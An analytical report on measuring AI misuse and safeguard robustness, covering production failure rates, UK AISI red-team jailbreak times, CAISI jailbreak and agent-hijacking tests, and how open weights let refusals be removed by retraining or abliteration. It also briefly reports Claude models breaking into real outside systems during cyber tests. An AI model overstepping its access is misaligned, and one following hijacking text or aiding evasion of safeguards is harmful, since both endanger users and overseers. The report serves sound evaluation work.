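The hard tests suggest that 11% of failures on psychosis and mania remained after the update, while the production estimate implies 35%. The gap is similar for emotional reliance. The most likely reason is that OpenAI chose the hard test conversations for their tendency to draw bad answers, the same selection effect as in its static jailbreak test. The two figures for suicide and self-harm nearly agree, but that production estimate also reflects other safeguards OpenAI introduced at the time.

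OpenAI gives no starting rate for production, so the 65% reduction could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. Clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI cautions that small differences in method can substantially change its figures for such rare conversations.

OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a model went from failing on all of these messages to failing on none, its compliance rate over all messages would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. But in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show such signs, or 700 in every million.

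OpenAI's follow-up on the same subjects, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reported only gains on hard cases, such as a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not report the change in production, which is a pity because the earlier pair of figures is among the most useful things a developer has published on this question.

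### How common attacks are

Most of the people in those conversations were in distress, not attacking the model. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many users attack it, and the available figures each measure something else.

The production rates from Williams and colleagues count all unsafe answers, regardless of who asked or how. For GPT-5.4, the rates for the nine content policies add up to about 274 per 100,000 answers, or 0.27%, if no answer broke two policies at once. Estimating the number of harmful requests would require knowing how often the model refuses them. For example, GPT-5.4 gave 15.9 answers per 100,000 that helped with violent wrongdoing. If it failed on one in ten requests for such help, users made about 159 of these requests per 100,000 messages, counting jailbreaks and plain requests together. If it failed on one in a hundred, they made about 1,590.

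Developers also publish threat reports and counts of banned accounts. Threat reports are good evidence that a type of misuse happens and of how it works, which helps in writing a realistic threat model. It is hard to infer from them how often the misuse happens, because they describe only cases that investigators found and chose to write up. A count of bans can rise because abuse grew or because detection improved, and one persistent person may account for dozens of banned accounts.

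If a developer detects 100 attacks per million conversations, the true rate is about 111 per million if it catches 90% of attacks and 1,000 if it catches 10%. The attacks it detects are also likely to be the clumsier ones, because a good jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless to the classifier, and a careful attacker spreads the work over several sessions or accounts. A developer could plant known attacks in its traffic and count how many its monitors catch, but that would give the detection rate only for known methods.

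Outsiders can read every conversation in a public chat log, so they don't have to rely on a developer's own monitoring. The best-known collection, WildChat, contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 between ChatGPT and people who agreed to publication in return for free access. The prospect of publication would presumably deter anyone planning a serious crime. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with newer models, and the resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to give outsiders a rough idea of how often a model misbehaves in ordinary chat, but it doesn't show that WildChat is a good guide to how often people attack models now.

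### Rare and severe misuse

Even with a perfect sample of its traffic and a perfect grader, a developer would learn little about the worst misuse from the measured rate, partly because of sample size. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, yet it would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations. The Astra simulation produced no flags at level 4, the most severe, but 54,218 tasks are only enough to put the rate of such flags below about one in 18,000, at 95% confidence.

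A serious problem can look small when it is reported as a rate, as incidents at Anthropic show. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were wrongly connected to the internet. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. It found the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed, then scanned about 481 million and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500 because such an incident was impossible in most of the added transcripts. These cases involved the models' own actions in tests, but a rate of user misuse shrinks in the same way when the total includes many harmless conversations, such as requests for recipes or homework help.

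Sample size is the easier problem to solve. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then weighting the results to correct for it. For example, a developer that samples suspicious conversations at 100 times the normal rate can count each failure among them as a hundredth of a failure. This gives a much better estimate of how often rare failures occur, using the same amount of compute.

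This doesn't help with attacks missing from the old traffic. The logged attackers were working on an older model, and because the simulation regenerates only one answer, they can't respond to what the new model says. Simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the researchers' estimates of average behaviour, but an adaptive attacker depends on the later turns. A more capable model may also attract people who had no use for the last one. Astra can find and exploit software flaws that its predecessors couldn't, and conversations from before its release don't show what criminals would do with that ability. OpenAI accordingly describes deployment simulation as a complement to red-teaming, not a replacement for it.

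## Safeguard testing by the UK AI Security Institute

Red-teaming can cover adaptive attackers, which replayed conversations miss, and the UK government has a red team at its AI Security Institute (AISI). Between November 2023 and December 2025, AISI tested more than 30 leading AI systems for dangerous abilities and for how well their safeguards resist misuse. It tests models before and after release, and according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), its findings help companies consider the risks when making deployment decisions.

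Developers have no legal duty to give AISI access, and AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". The developer therefore decides which version AISI attacks, how much of the safeguards' inner workings it can see, and how long it gets before release. In exchange, the company learns of weaknesses it can fix. AISI says its red-teaming with the two companies revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in biosecurity alone. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, says in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, that the companies then "try to fix it, report something back to us".

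AISI tells developers more about its test results than it tells the public. For its first two years, it shared results mainly within government and with developers, and its main public report does not name the models in its safeguard tests. Most of its public results on named models appear in the developers' own system cards.

### Hours instead of percentages

AISI measures how much expert time its red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak, whereas a compliance rate measures how often a given attack works. AISI counts a universal jailbreak as strong if it reliably extracts forbidden information that is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. This measure covers skilled, persistent attackers who can try as often as the time allows, not ordinary users.

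Testing with public jailbreaks and testing by expert red-teamers can produce very different results for the same product. Anthropic gave the launch version of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards to AISI and to an unnamed partner. The partner tried 30 public jailbreaks and found that Fable 5 complied with 0% of harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks. Within a few hours, AISI's red-teamers had a jailbreak that got answers to single-message questions of this kind. The two sets of questions may have differed, but both results can easily be right, because safeguards that block jailbreaks copied from the internet can still fail against a skilled team that develops its own.

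### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, but the time this took varied greatly, as the table shows. The first row comes from the report, and the others come from *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies's talk from the same month, discussed earlier.

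| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Developer, recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Subject, same model | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |

The top row is the source of AISI's best-known finding, a 40-fold rise in the effort needed to find a working attack. AISI's expert used an already public attack on the older system but had to develop a new one for the newer system. The two attacks worked about equally well.

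The bottom row shows that changing the category of misuse made almost as much difference as six months of progress on the best-defended category, which should temper any optimism. AISI attributes the gap to developers often building monitoring models for only one category of misuse, and to categories with few legitimate uses being easier to block without annoying honest users. Coverage was uneven even within a category, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

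AISI attributes the improvement to developers' effort and doubts that more capable models become safer by themselves. As evidence, it cites a public attack competition in which differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The competition measured average success rates rather than hours, so it supports the claim only indirectly. But the explanation fits the table, since a model's general ability is the same whichever subject the attacker asks about.

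AISI attaches several caveats to the 40-fold figure. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, so the rise is weak evidence about other areas. Compliance also doesn't establish danger, because the answers may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to use them. AISI also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack.

The difference in search times could also reflect luck. AISI doesn't say how many searches each figure is based on, and there may have been only one per system. If the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour, as in the calculation for Trajectory Labs, the ratio of two search times has a 1 in 40 chance of being more than 39 times too high, and the same chance of being more than 39 times too low. An observed ratio of 40 would then be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio of anything from about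 1 to about 1,560.

That is probably too pessimistic, because applying a known attack takes a fairly predictable amount of time. Still, the exact multiple is not very reliable. The fact that AISI needed a new attack for the newer system is better evidence of progress.

AISI said it would publish regular editions, but the December 2025 report appears to be the only one so far. AISI's research pages still pointed readers to that edition in late November 2026.

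### Results on named models in 2026

AISI's published safeguard results for 2026 mostly concern cybersecurity, so it would be a mistake to set them beside the seven hours for biology.

| Model | Reported effort | What the jailbreak achieved | Position at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Six hours of expert work | Disallowed content on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including agent tasks | Safeguards updated, final version unverified |
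| Claude Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of agent tasks | Testing still under way |
| GPT-5.6 | Often within hours, in every round | Long agent tasks, with the model's abilities apparently intact | Reported jailbreaks addressed, more expected |

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI defeated an earlier version with a six-hour attack. AISI couldn't check whether the final configuration worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The Decoder also reported this gap in its coverage of AISI's account of the tests. OpenAI says the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other outside testers, but it doesn't say the same about AISI's. Readers therefore can't tell how long the released version would have withstood an attack.

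The GPT-5.6 result is the most worrying of the three. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system, but AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks every time, including ones that let the model carry out long tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI had extensive grey-box access, including the exact wording of the safeguard policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI rightly points out that real attackers would have none of this feedback.

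But OpenAI's own threat model treats these jailbreaks as the most important. A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and OpenAI argues that needing a separate jailbreak for each one would make the attack uneconomical. OpenAI also says it wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find such a jailbreak. AISI found one within hours, which is hard to reconcile with that aim unless its special access saved it a great deal of time.

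OpenAI's other evidence looked much better. Its automated search for jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. With the best universal jailbreak it found, the model could at first solve 10% of the tasks on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, with the safeguards on. After OpenAI added mitigations, that attack scored 0%. Four private firms also tested the system for more than a month, and OpenAI addressed everything they found before launch. AISI's repeated successes are a reason for caution about such results. A 0% score for a jailbreak the developer has already fixed shows that the fix works, but it is weak evidence about how hard the next jailbreak will be to find. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

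Fable 5 did better, though it's unclear by how much. With two more days of work, AISI extended its early jailbreak to agent tasks and sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps. AISI couldn't reliably get the model to complete long tasks, and was working on changes to the attack that might achieve this. It doesn't use the word "universal" in its account.

In the same card, Anthropic said it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Whether they met that standard depends on what counts as a break. If answers to single questions count, the safeguards failed within hours. Anthropic would presumably consider complete agent tasks more important, since it saw them as the route to widespread abuse and weighted the classifiers' training towards them. By that measure, the safeguards were still holding after a little over two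 days, and Anthropic released the model before AISI had finished testing.

AISI also tested early versions of Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber blocks. The model completed a full simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. AISI judged it capable of attacking small, poorly secured business networks once inside them, though the simulations had no human defenders.

OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for GPT-6 Astra covers its own red-teaming, SecureBio and four private firms, but includes no AISI result. The gap is notable because Astra has a "Critical" cybersecurity rating and AISI had broken the previous model's safeguards in every round of testing. OpenAI reran previously reported jailbreaks against Astra but doesn't say whether they included AISI's. In September, AISI published a study of whether Astra carries out unauthorised cyberattacks of its own accord in simulations,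 which is a separate question from whether a user can jailbreak it. AISI may not have tested Astra's safeguards, or the result may be unpublished, and outsiders can't tell which because the arrangement is voluntary.

### How the findings reached readers, and what they changed

Anthropic published AISI's findings in AISI's own words, including the warning that the results were interim and the prediction that an improved attack might succeed. OpenAI wrote its own summary of AISI's findings, but it states plainly in its paragraph on GPT-5.6 that AISI succeeded in every round and expects to do so again.

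Neither company gave the results much prominence. Anthropic's executive summary for Fable 5 makes the same "extremely difficult" claim as the later Fable 5.1 card, but doesn't mention that a government team got answers to offensive questions within hours. OpenAI's paragraph on AISI comes deep in a long chapter on safeguards, after the more favourable results from its own search and from the private firms.

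OpenAI changed its safeguards for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in response to AISI's findings. There is much less evidence that the findings affected whether or when a model was released. None of the developers' accounts of AISI's tests in the three cases mentions a resulting delay or restriction. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without AISI's confirmation that the fixes worked, and released GPT-5.6 even though AISI expected more jailbreaks. That summer's restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 came from the US government, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

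Developers could reasonably argue that if AISI can eventually break every system, a rule forbidding release after any universal jailbreak would forbid every release. A workable rule would have to set a minimum time that safeguards must withstand attack, and state the access and kind of task it applies to. Anthropic's "several days" is a start, but OpenAI's "considerable time and effort" is too vague for a test to disprove.

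### What the time depends on

Davies said in the December 2025 talk that time to jailbreak was "a pretty rough metric" and that AISI was working on better ones. The 2026 results show some of the reasons the metric is rough.

The reports don't use a common unit for testing time. "Six hours of expert red-teaming" sounds like working time, whereas "within a few hours of access" could be elapsed time. If three people worked eight-hour days on Fable 5, "two additional days" would be 48 hours of expert work. Neither developer says how many people were involved.

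The two days AISI spent on Fable 5 also include preparation that it won't have to repeat, because it had to adapt its methods substantially before it could attack the model in long agent tasks. For this reason, and because its testing window was so short, AISI warned that the time was not a measure of Fable 5's relative robustness and wasn't directly comparable with its tests of other models. The difference between two days for Fable 5 and six hours for GPT-5.5 is therefore not a sound basis for ranking Fable 5 higher.

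Knowledge of earlier attacks can greatly shorten the time testers need to break a system's safeguards, as it did for the ten-minute system. It also makes trends hard to interpret. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, the red team develops more sophisticated attacks. If AISI's testers became twice as fast over a year while a developer's safeguards became twice as strong, the measured time wouldn't show the developer's improvement. The best comparison would have one team attack several models in the same month with the same tools. AISI's comparison between developers, 30 minutes against five hours, seems closer to this than the 40-fold figure is.

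Anthropic's other tests of Fable 5's safeguards offer some evidence about how well the hours AISI spent predict how long others would need. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply it to Claude Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on agent tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. So even a published method may require skill that other professionals don't have.

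A public competition against similar safeguards supports the same conclusion. By June 5, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took about 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that each worked on a single, simpler task. The comparison with AISI's few hours isn't exact, since participants had to get the model through whole tasks, couldn't automate their attacks through the API and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Still, AISI's time is a poor guide to how long an ordinary attacker would need. A government hacking unit, with more staff and private tools, might well be faster than AISI.

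FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol costs more than $14,000. If AISI's experts needed ten hours and cost $500 an hour, a generous rate assumed here for illustration, their jailbreak would have cost $5,000. The gap could come from their expertise, their grey-box access, or fixes that OpenAI made before FAR.AI tested the public version. A developer could cheaply test how much access matters by giving two equally skilled teams the same system, only one with grey-box feedback, and publishing how long each took.

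### After the first success

If a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find and a thousand people then use it, the average search time is about 25 seconds per person. The time needed to find a jailbreak is therefore a poor measure of danger unless readers also know how long the jailbreak keeps working.

A simple model makes the connection. Suppose attackers around the world put in H expert hours a day between them, a search takes μ hours on average, and whoever succeeds publishes at once. The developer then needs F days to fix the hole, after which the search begins again. The share of the time during which a working jailbreak is public is

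F / (F + μ/H)

With seven expert hours a day and a fix that takes one day, this gives:

| Average time to find a jailbreak | Share of the time one is public |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% |
| 7 hours | 50% |
| 70 hours | 9% |

In biology, AISI measured a rise in search time from ten minutes to seven hours. In this example, that improvement helps but still leaves the system open half the time. A further tenfold rise makes a much bigger difference, and so would a tenfold cut in repair time, from a day to 2.4 hours, because only the ratio between the two times matters. AISI measures only the search time. OpenAI says it has a rapid-response team and Anthropic promises to update its defences quickly after a public jailbreak, but neither gives a target time.

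The model is too favorable to the developer in one respect. Criminals who find a jailbreak have good reason to keep it private, and the developer can't fix a jailbreak it hasn't noticed. A private jailbreak is available to fewer people, but it may keep working for months.

AISI accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". Its length depends largely on models with public weights, because developers can't patch them after release. In December 2025, AISI cited outside estimates that these models trailed the leading closed models by four to eight months. If the gap is the same for dangerous abilities, even perfect safeguards on closed models would delay wide availability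 by only about that long.

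## Evaluations by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's counterpart to AISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI's published jailbreak results mostly compare American and Chinese models under attacks that almost anyone could copy from the internet, whereas AISI's best-known results measure how long experts need to break a system's safeguards.

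CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into CAISI at President Trump's direction (NIST, 2025). In September 2026 Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It published all its evaluations of Chinese models under the name CAISI.

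According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses adversaries' systems for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence. But the center is also industry's main contact in the federal government, and it is responsible for guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. It therefore has some stake in how American products compare with Chinese ones.

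### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI started with three from DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1), which it compared with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

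NIST's announcement doesn't give the number of requests or the share that each model answered without the jailbreak. The missing baseline matters more for interpreting the 94%. A model that already answered 90% of plain requests would have hardly any safeguards to break, while one that went from 0% to 94% would have safeguards that a copied prompt can defeat. A later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, is in the second group. Struppek and colleagues found that it blocked every harmful request they asked directly, but low-skill attacks almost always succeeded.

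CAISI also tested agent hijacking, its name for indirect prompt injection. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the US frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

NIST's announcement gives only the ratio, but press accounts of the full evaluation give some of the underlying rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rate for theft of two-factor login codes, and *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* (Daily Security Review) gives the rate for phishing.

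| Test | DeepSeek | US models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests, common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | NIST |
| Restricted requests, public jailbreaks | 95–100% | 5–12% | Ticong |
| Hijacked agent tries to steal two-factor codes | 37% (R1) | 4% | Ticong |
| Hijacked agent writes phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading US model) | Daily Security Review |

At these rates, the hijacking gap was also large in absolute terms. But a ratio becomes unstable when one rate is near zero. The ratio is about nine for two-factor codes and infinite for phishing, though the gap in percentage points is only modestly wider for phishing.

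### Someone with a copied prompt

CAISI's jailbreak test simulates an attacker with little skill who finds a known prompt and pastes it in. The hijacking test simulates a third party who can put text where the agent will read it but has no access to the user's account. Both scenarios are realistic, and presumably far more people can copy a prompt than invent one.

Fixed public attacks also suit comparisons between products, because CAISI can run the same prompts on every model with the same effort, and the results don't depend on how well its staff perform at the time. As with any fixed attacks, though, developers may have trained their models against them.

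The results are weak evidence of how well the models would resist a determined expert. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. With enough expert time, the 8% for US models would probably rise much closer to the 94% for R1-0528. The gap between the two figures measures how much harder the US models were for an unskilled attacker to jailbreak.

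CAISI's earlier work on hijacking shows how much the attacker's effort matters. CAISI used AgentDojo, the public benchmark that xAI also uses, to attack agents running on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The model had ranked among the most resistant to hijacking on AgentDojo, but attacks tailored to it succeeded far more often than known attacks.

### Later evaluations

CAISI has evaluated at least four more Chinese models, but it published new refusal and hijacking results side by side in only one of those evaluations.

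| Model evaluated | Published | Main comparison models | Malicious requests | Agent hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, earlier DeepSeek models | Not reported | Not reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 to 4.8, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 | With and without a jailbreak | Public and adaptive attacks |
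| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, leading US models | Exploit and network-attack tasks only | Not reported |

CAISI measured the abilities, adoption and political censorship of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported the abilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. These two evaluations do not show whether Chinese developers were closing the gap of 94% against 8%.

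CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is much more informative about safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable model with downloadable weights at the time. CAISI wrote 30 single-message requests for help with offensive cyber operations, covering attack planning, exploits, sabotage and getting past defences. Much cyber work has both legitimate and harmful uses, so each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI sent the requests without a jailbreak, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model being tested. An AI grader counted the answers that complied fully.

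GLM-5.2 complied with few of the requests either way. The best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. xAI similarly found that Grok 4.1 helped less often once a jailbreak was added. CAISI gives the capability scores in a table but only plots these rates.

Thirty requests are enough to distinguish a model that answers nearly all of them from one that answers almost none, but too few to rank two models that each answer only a few. If a model answered three of the 30, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate on similar requests would be about 2% to 27%.

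Choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks is also a weaker test than it sounds, because CAISI picks one jailbreak per model, while a real attacker can switch between them. If 30 jailbreaks each worked on a random 5% of requests, the best one would score about 14% on average on a set of 30 requests, purely by luck. An attacker who tried every jailbreak on every request would get answers to 79% of the requests. Real jailbreaks overlap more than this, so the actual difference would be smaller, but CAISI could use the same tests to report both the best single jailbreak's score and the share of requests that at least one jailbreak got answered.

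### Refusing the question and doing the work

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, the exploit-writing benchmark that OpenAI used on Astra. All ten involved flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For these tasks, CAISI counted how many messages, up to 300, a model completed before it refused or a safeguard blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused.

The same model therefore looks well protected or wide open depending on whether the request announces its purpose.

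Whether the exploit tasks count as failures is debatable, because defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and the task need not suggest a crime. CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive cyber work when the framing isn't openly malicious. But a criminal has no reason to mention the crime, so for cyber misuse the exploit tasks are probably the better guide to what help an attacker could get.

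GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the result doesn't show how much they would help someone build a weapon.

CAISI's next report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was written jointly with Britain's AISI and has no question set. It found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop the model from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network. The model completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to 45%. The simulation also had no defenders and was deliberately built with a path to the goal.

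### How CAISI tests hijacking now

By the time of the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI had built a private hijacking benchmark, HijackEval. An agent works in a simulated office, where CAISI hides attacks among invented emails, calendar events and documents. The evaluation covered 12 combinations of four malicious tasks and three hiding places. For each model and combination, CAISI used one set of scenarios to choose the best of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack on another set so that chance success during selection wouldn't inflate the result.

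None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated attacker to search for attacks tailored to each model, and plotted the success rate of the best attack found against the number of candidates tried. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models.

The curve is the more useful result, as with OpenAI's multi-turn test. It also needn't shift as the testers improve, unlike AISI's hours, because CAISI can run the same version of its attacker against old and new models. The evidence is still limited, since the adaptive test covered one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs.

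### What open weights do to a refusal rate

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot let anyone download the weights of these models. Moonshot had planned to release Kimi K3's weights by July 27, four days after the joint assessment came out, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms the release.

Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak. They can retrain the model on a modest number of examples in which it complies, or use a method called abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and suppresses it. They can also download a copy that somebody else has already altered. They can run the model without external filters, and they have no account that a provider could suspend.

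So an attacker's cost is set by the cheapest route. If J is the cost of finding a jailbreak and M is the cost of getting a copy that doesn't refuse, then

cost of misuse = min(J, M)

Suppose altering the weights costs $200, an invented figure. Raising J from $50 to $200 then helps, but raising it further to $14,000 adds no protection against an attacker who can run the model. This is why CAISI calls its GLM-5.2 results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI tested no altered copies, so the reports don't show how much lower M is than J.

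The refusal rate still has some value because many casual users will reach large models through a hosting company. These models need expensive hardware (CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on high-end Nvidia data-centre chips), and if the host serves the unaltered model, its users get the same refusals. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, treats the growing popularity of Chinese open models as evidence that safeguards that depend on the developer have limits. That seems right for a serious attacker who can afford the hardware.

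Hijacking resistance differs from refusal because the person who controls the weights is the likely victim. A company running GLM-5.2 on its own servers does not want to remove the training that makes the model ignore a malicious email. CAISI's hijacking results are therefore about as useful to a buyer for an open model as for a closed one, and they deserve more attention than the refusal rates usually reported alongside them.

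### Which models make a fair comparison

In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their public system-level protections, including classifiers where the developer had set them up, and ran the Chinese models without such protections. CAISI's reason is that people would use the models in these forms, since someone who hosts GLM-5.2 gets the model without added protections.

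That is a fair comparison of products, but it can't show whose model is better trained to refuse. In the worked example at the start, adding a classifier cut harmful help twentyfold, so a Chinese model without a classifier and an American model with one could differ that much even with identical training. CAISI also didn't test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's online services, and it warns that results there might differ, especially for safeguards.

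CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with the system-level safeguards switched off. It could also have reported refusals for these versions, which would have helped show how much of the refusal behavior came from the models themselves rather than from the safeguards.

The 2025 comparison included gpt-oss, an American model with open weights, which serves as a partial control for openness. NIST's announcement gives one jailbreak figure for the US models together, so it doesn't show gpt-oss's result separately. Ticong gives a range of 5% to 12%, but doesn't say whether it runs across models or types of request. If it runs across the individual American models, gpt-oss resisted public jailbreaks nearly as well as the closed ones, and openness explains little of the gap.

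The choice of reference model also affected the claim about cost. NIST reported that one US model cost 35% less than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's smaller model. Daily Security Review notes that CAISI explained the pairing and acknowledged its limits. For the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI stated a rule that excluded American models if they scored significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also committed to its overall set of benchmarks before seeing the results. A similar rule for safeguard tests, matching models by ability and by how people access them, would answer most complaints about the reference models.

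### The political setting

NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results opens with Lutnick's statement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes open models, objects that NIST turned open science into a "security scare" and points out that the evaluation contains no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or data theft by DeepSeek.

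Hartford is right to distinguish a weak model from a deliberately harmful one. But a model that follows a stranger's instructions in an email is dangerous to its user even if its developer meant no harm, and the hijacking results support that narrower claim. Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI in general goes well beyond what a test of three models from one company can show. Others welcomed the findings, and Axios quoted one reaction that they confirm "what people have long warned" about Chinese models being easier to subvert.

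CAISI's later work gives some reason to trust its measurements despite the political setting. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American rival and that public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, and neither finding supports Lutnick's case. Politics is more likely to affect which models CAISI tests and which results it publishes than the measurements themselves.

That pressure has probably grown. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to two White House officials whom Lutnick had already invited to help manage the center. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment and warns that the models may behave differently in ways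 that ordinary evaluations don't detect. One example is a backdoor that opens only on a secret phrase. The center's mandate covers backdoors, but the GLM-5.2 assessment includes no test for them.

### American models before release

Much less is public about the center's testing of American models. NIST says the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates abilities that may threaten national security. NIST also says the center published a joint pre-deployment evaluation with its UK counterpart when it was the US AI Safety Institute. In early December 2026, NIST's news list included evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 but none devoted to an American model. The newer items are mostly guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI increases what people can do, which is open for comment until February 2027. The center also supports evaluations when federal agencies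 buy AI, under an agreement with the General Services Administration.

American models appear in the published jailbreak and hijacking results, but as reference models for Chinese ones. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, they were versions already on sale. Readers can learn from this how a released product resists copied attacks, but not what CAISI found before release, whether the developer fixed it, or whether the government was satisfied.

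Developers may publish some of CAISI's pre-release results. Anthropic doesn't name the partner that tested Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards, but the partner used 30 public jailbreaks and single-message requests, which closely resembles CAISI's method. The partner may have been CAISI, though another tester could easily have used a similar design.

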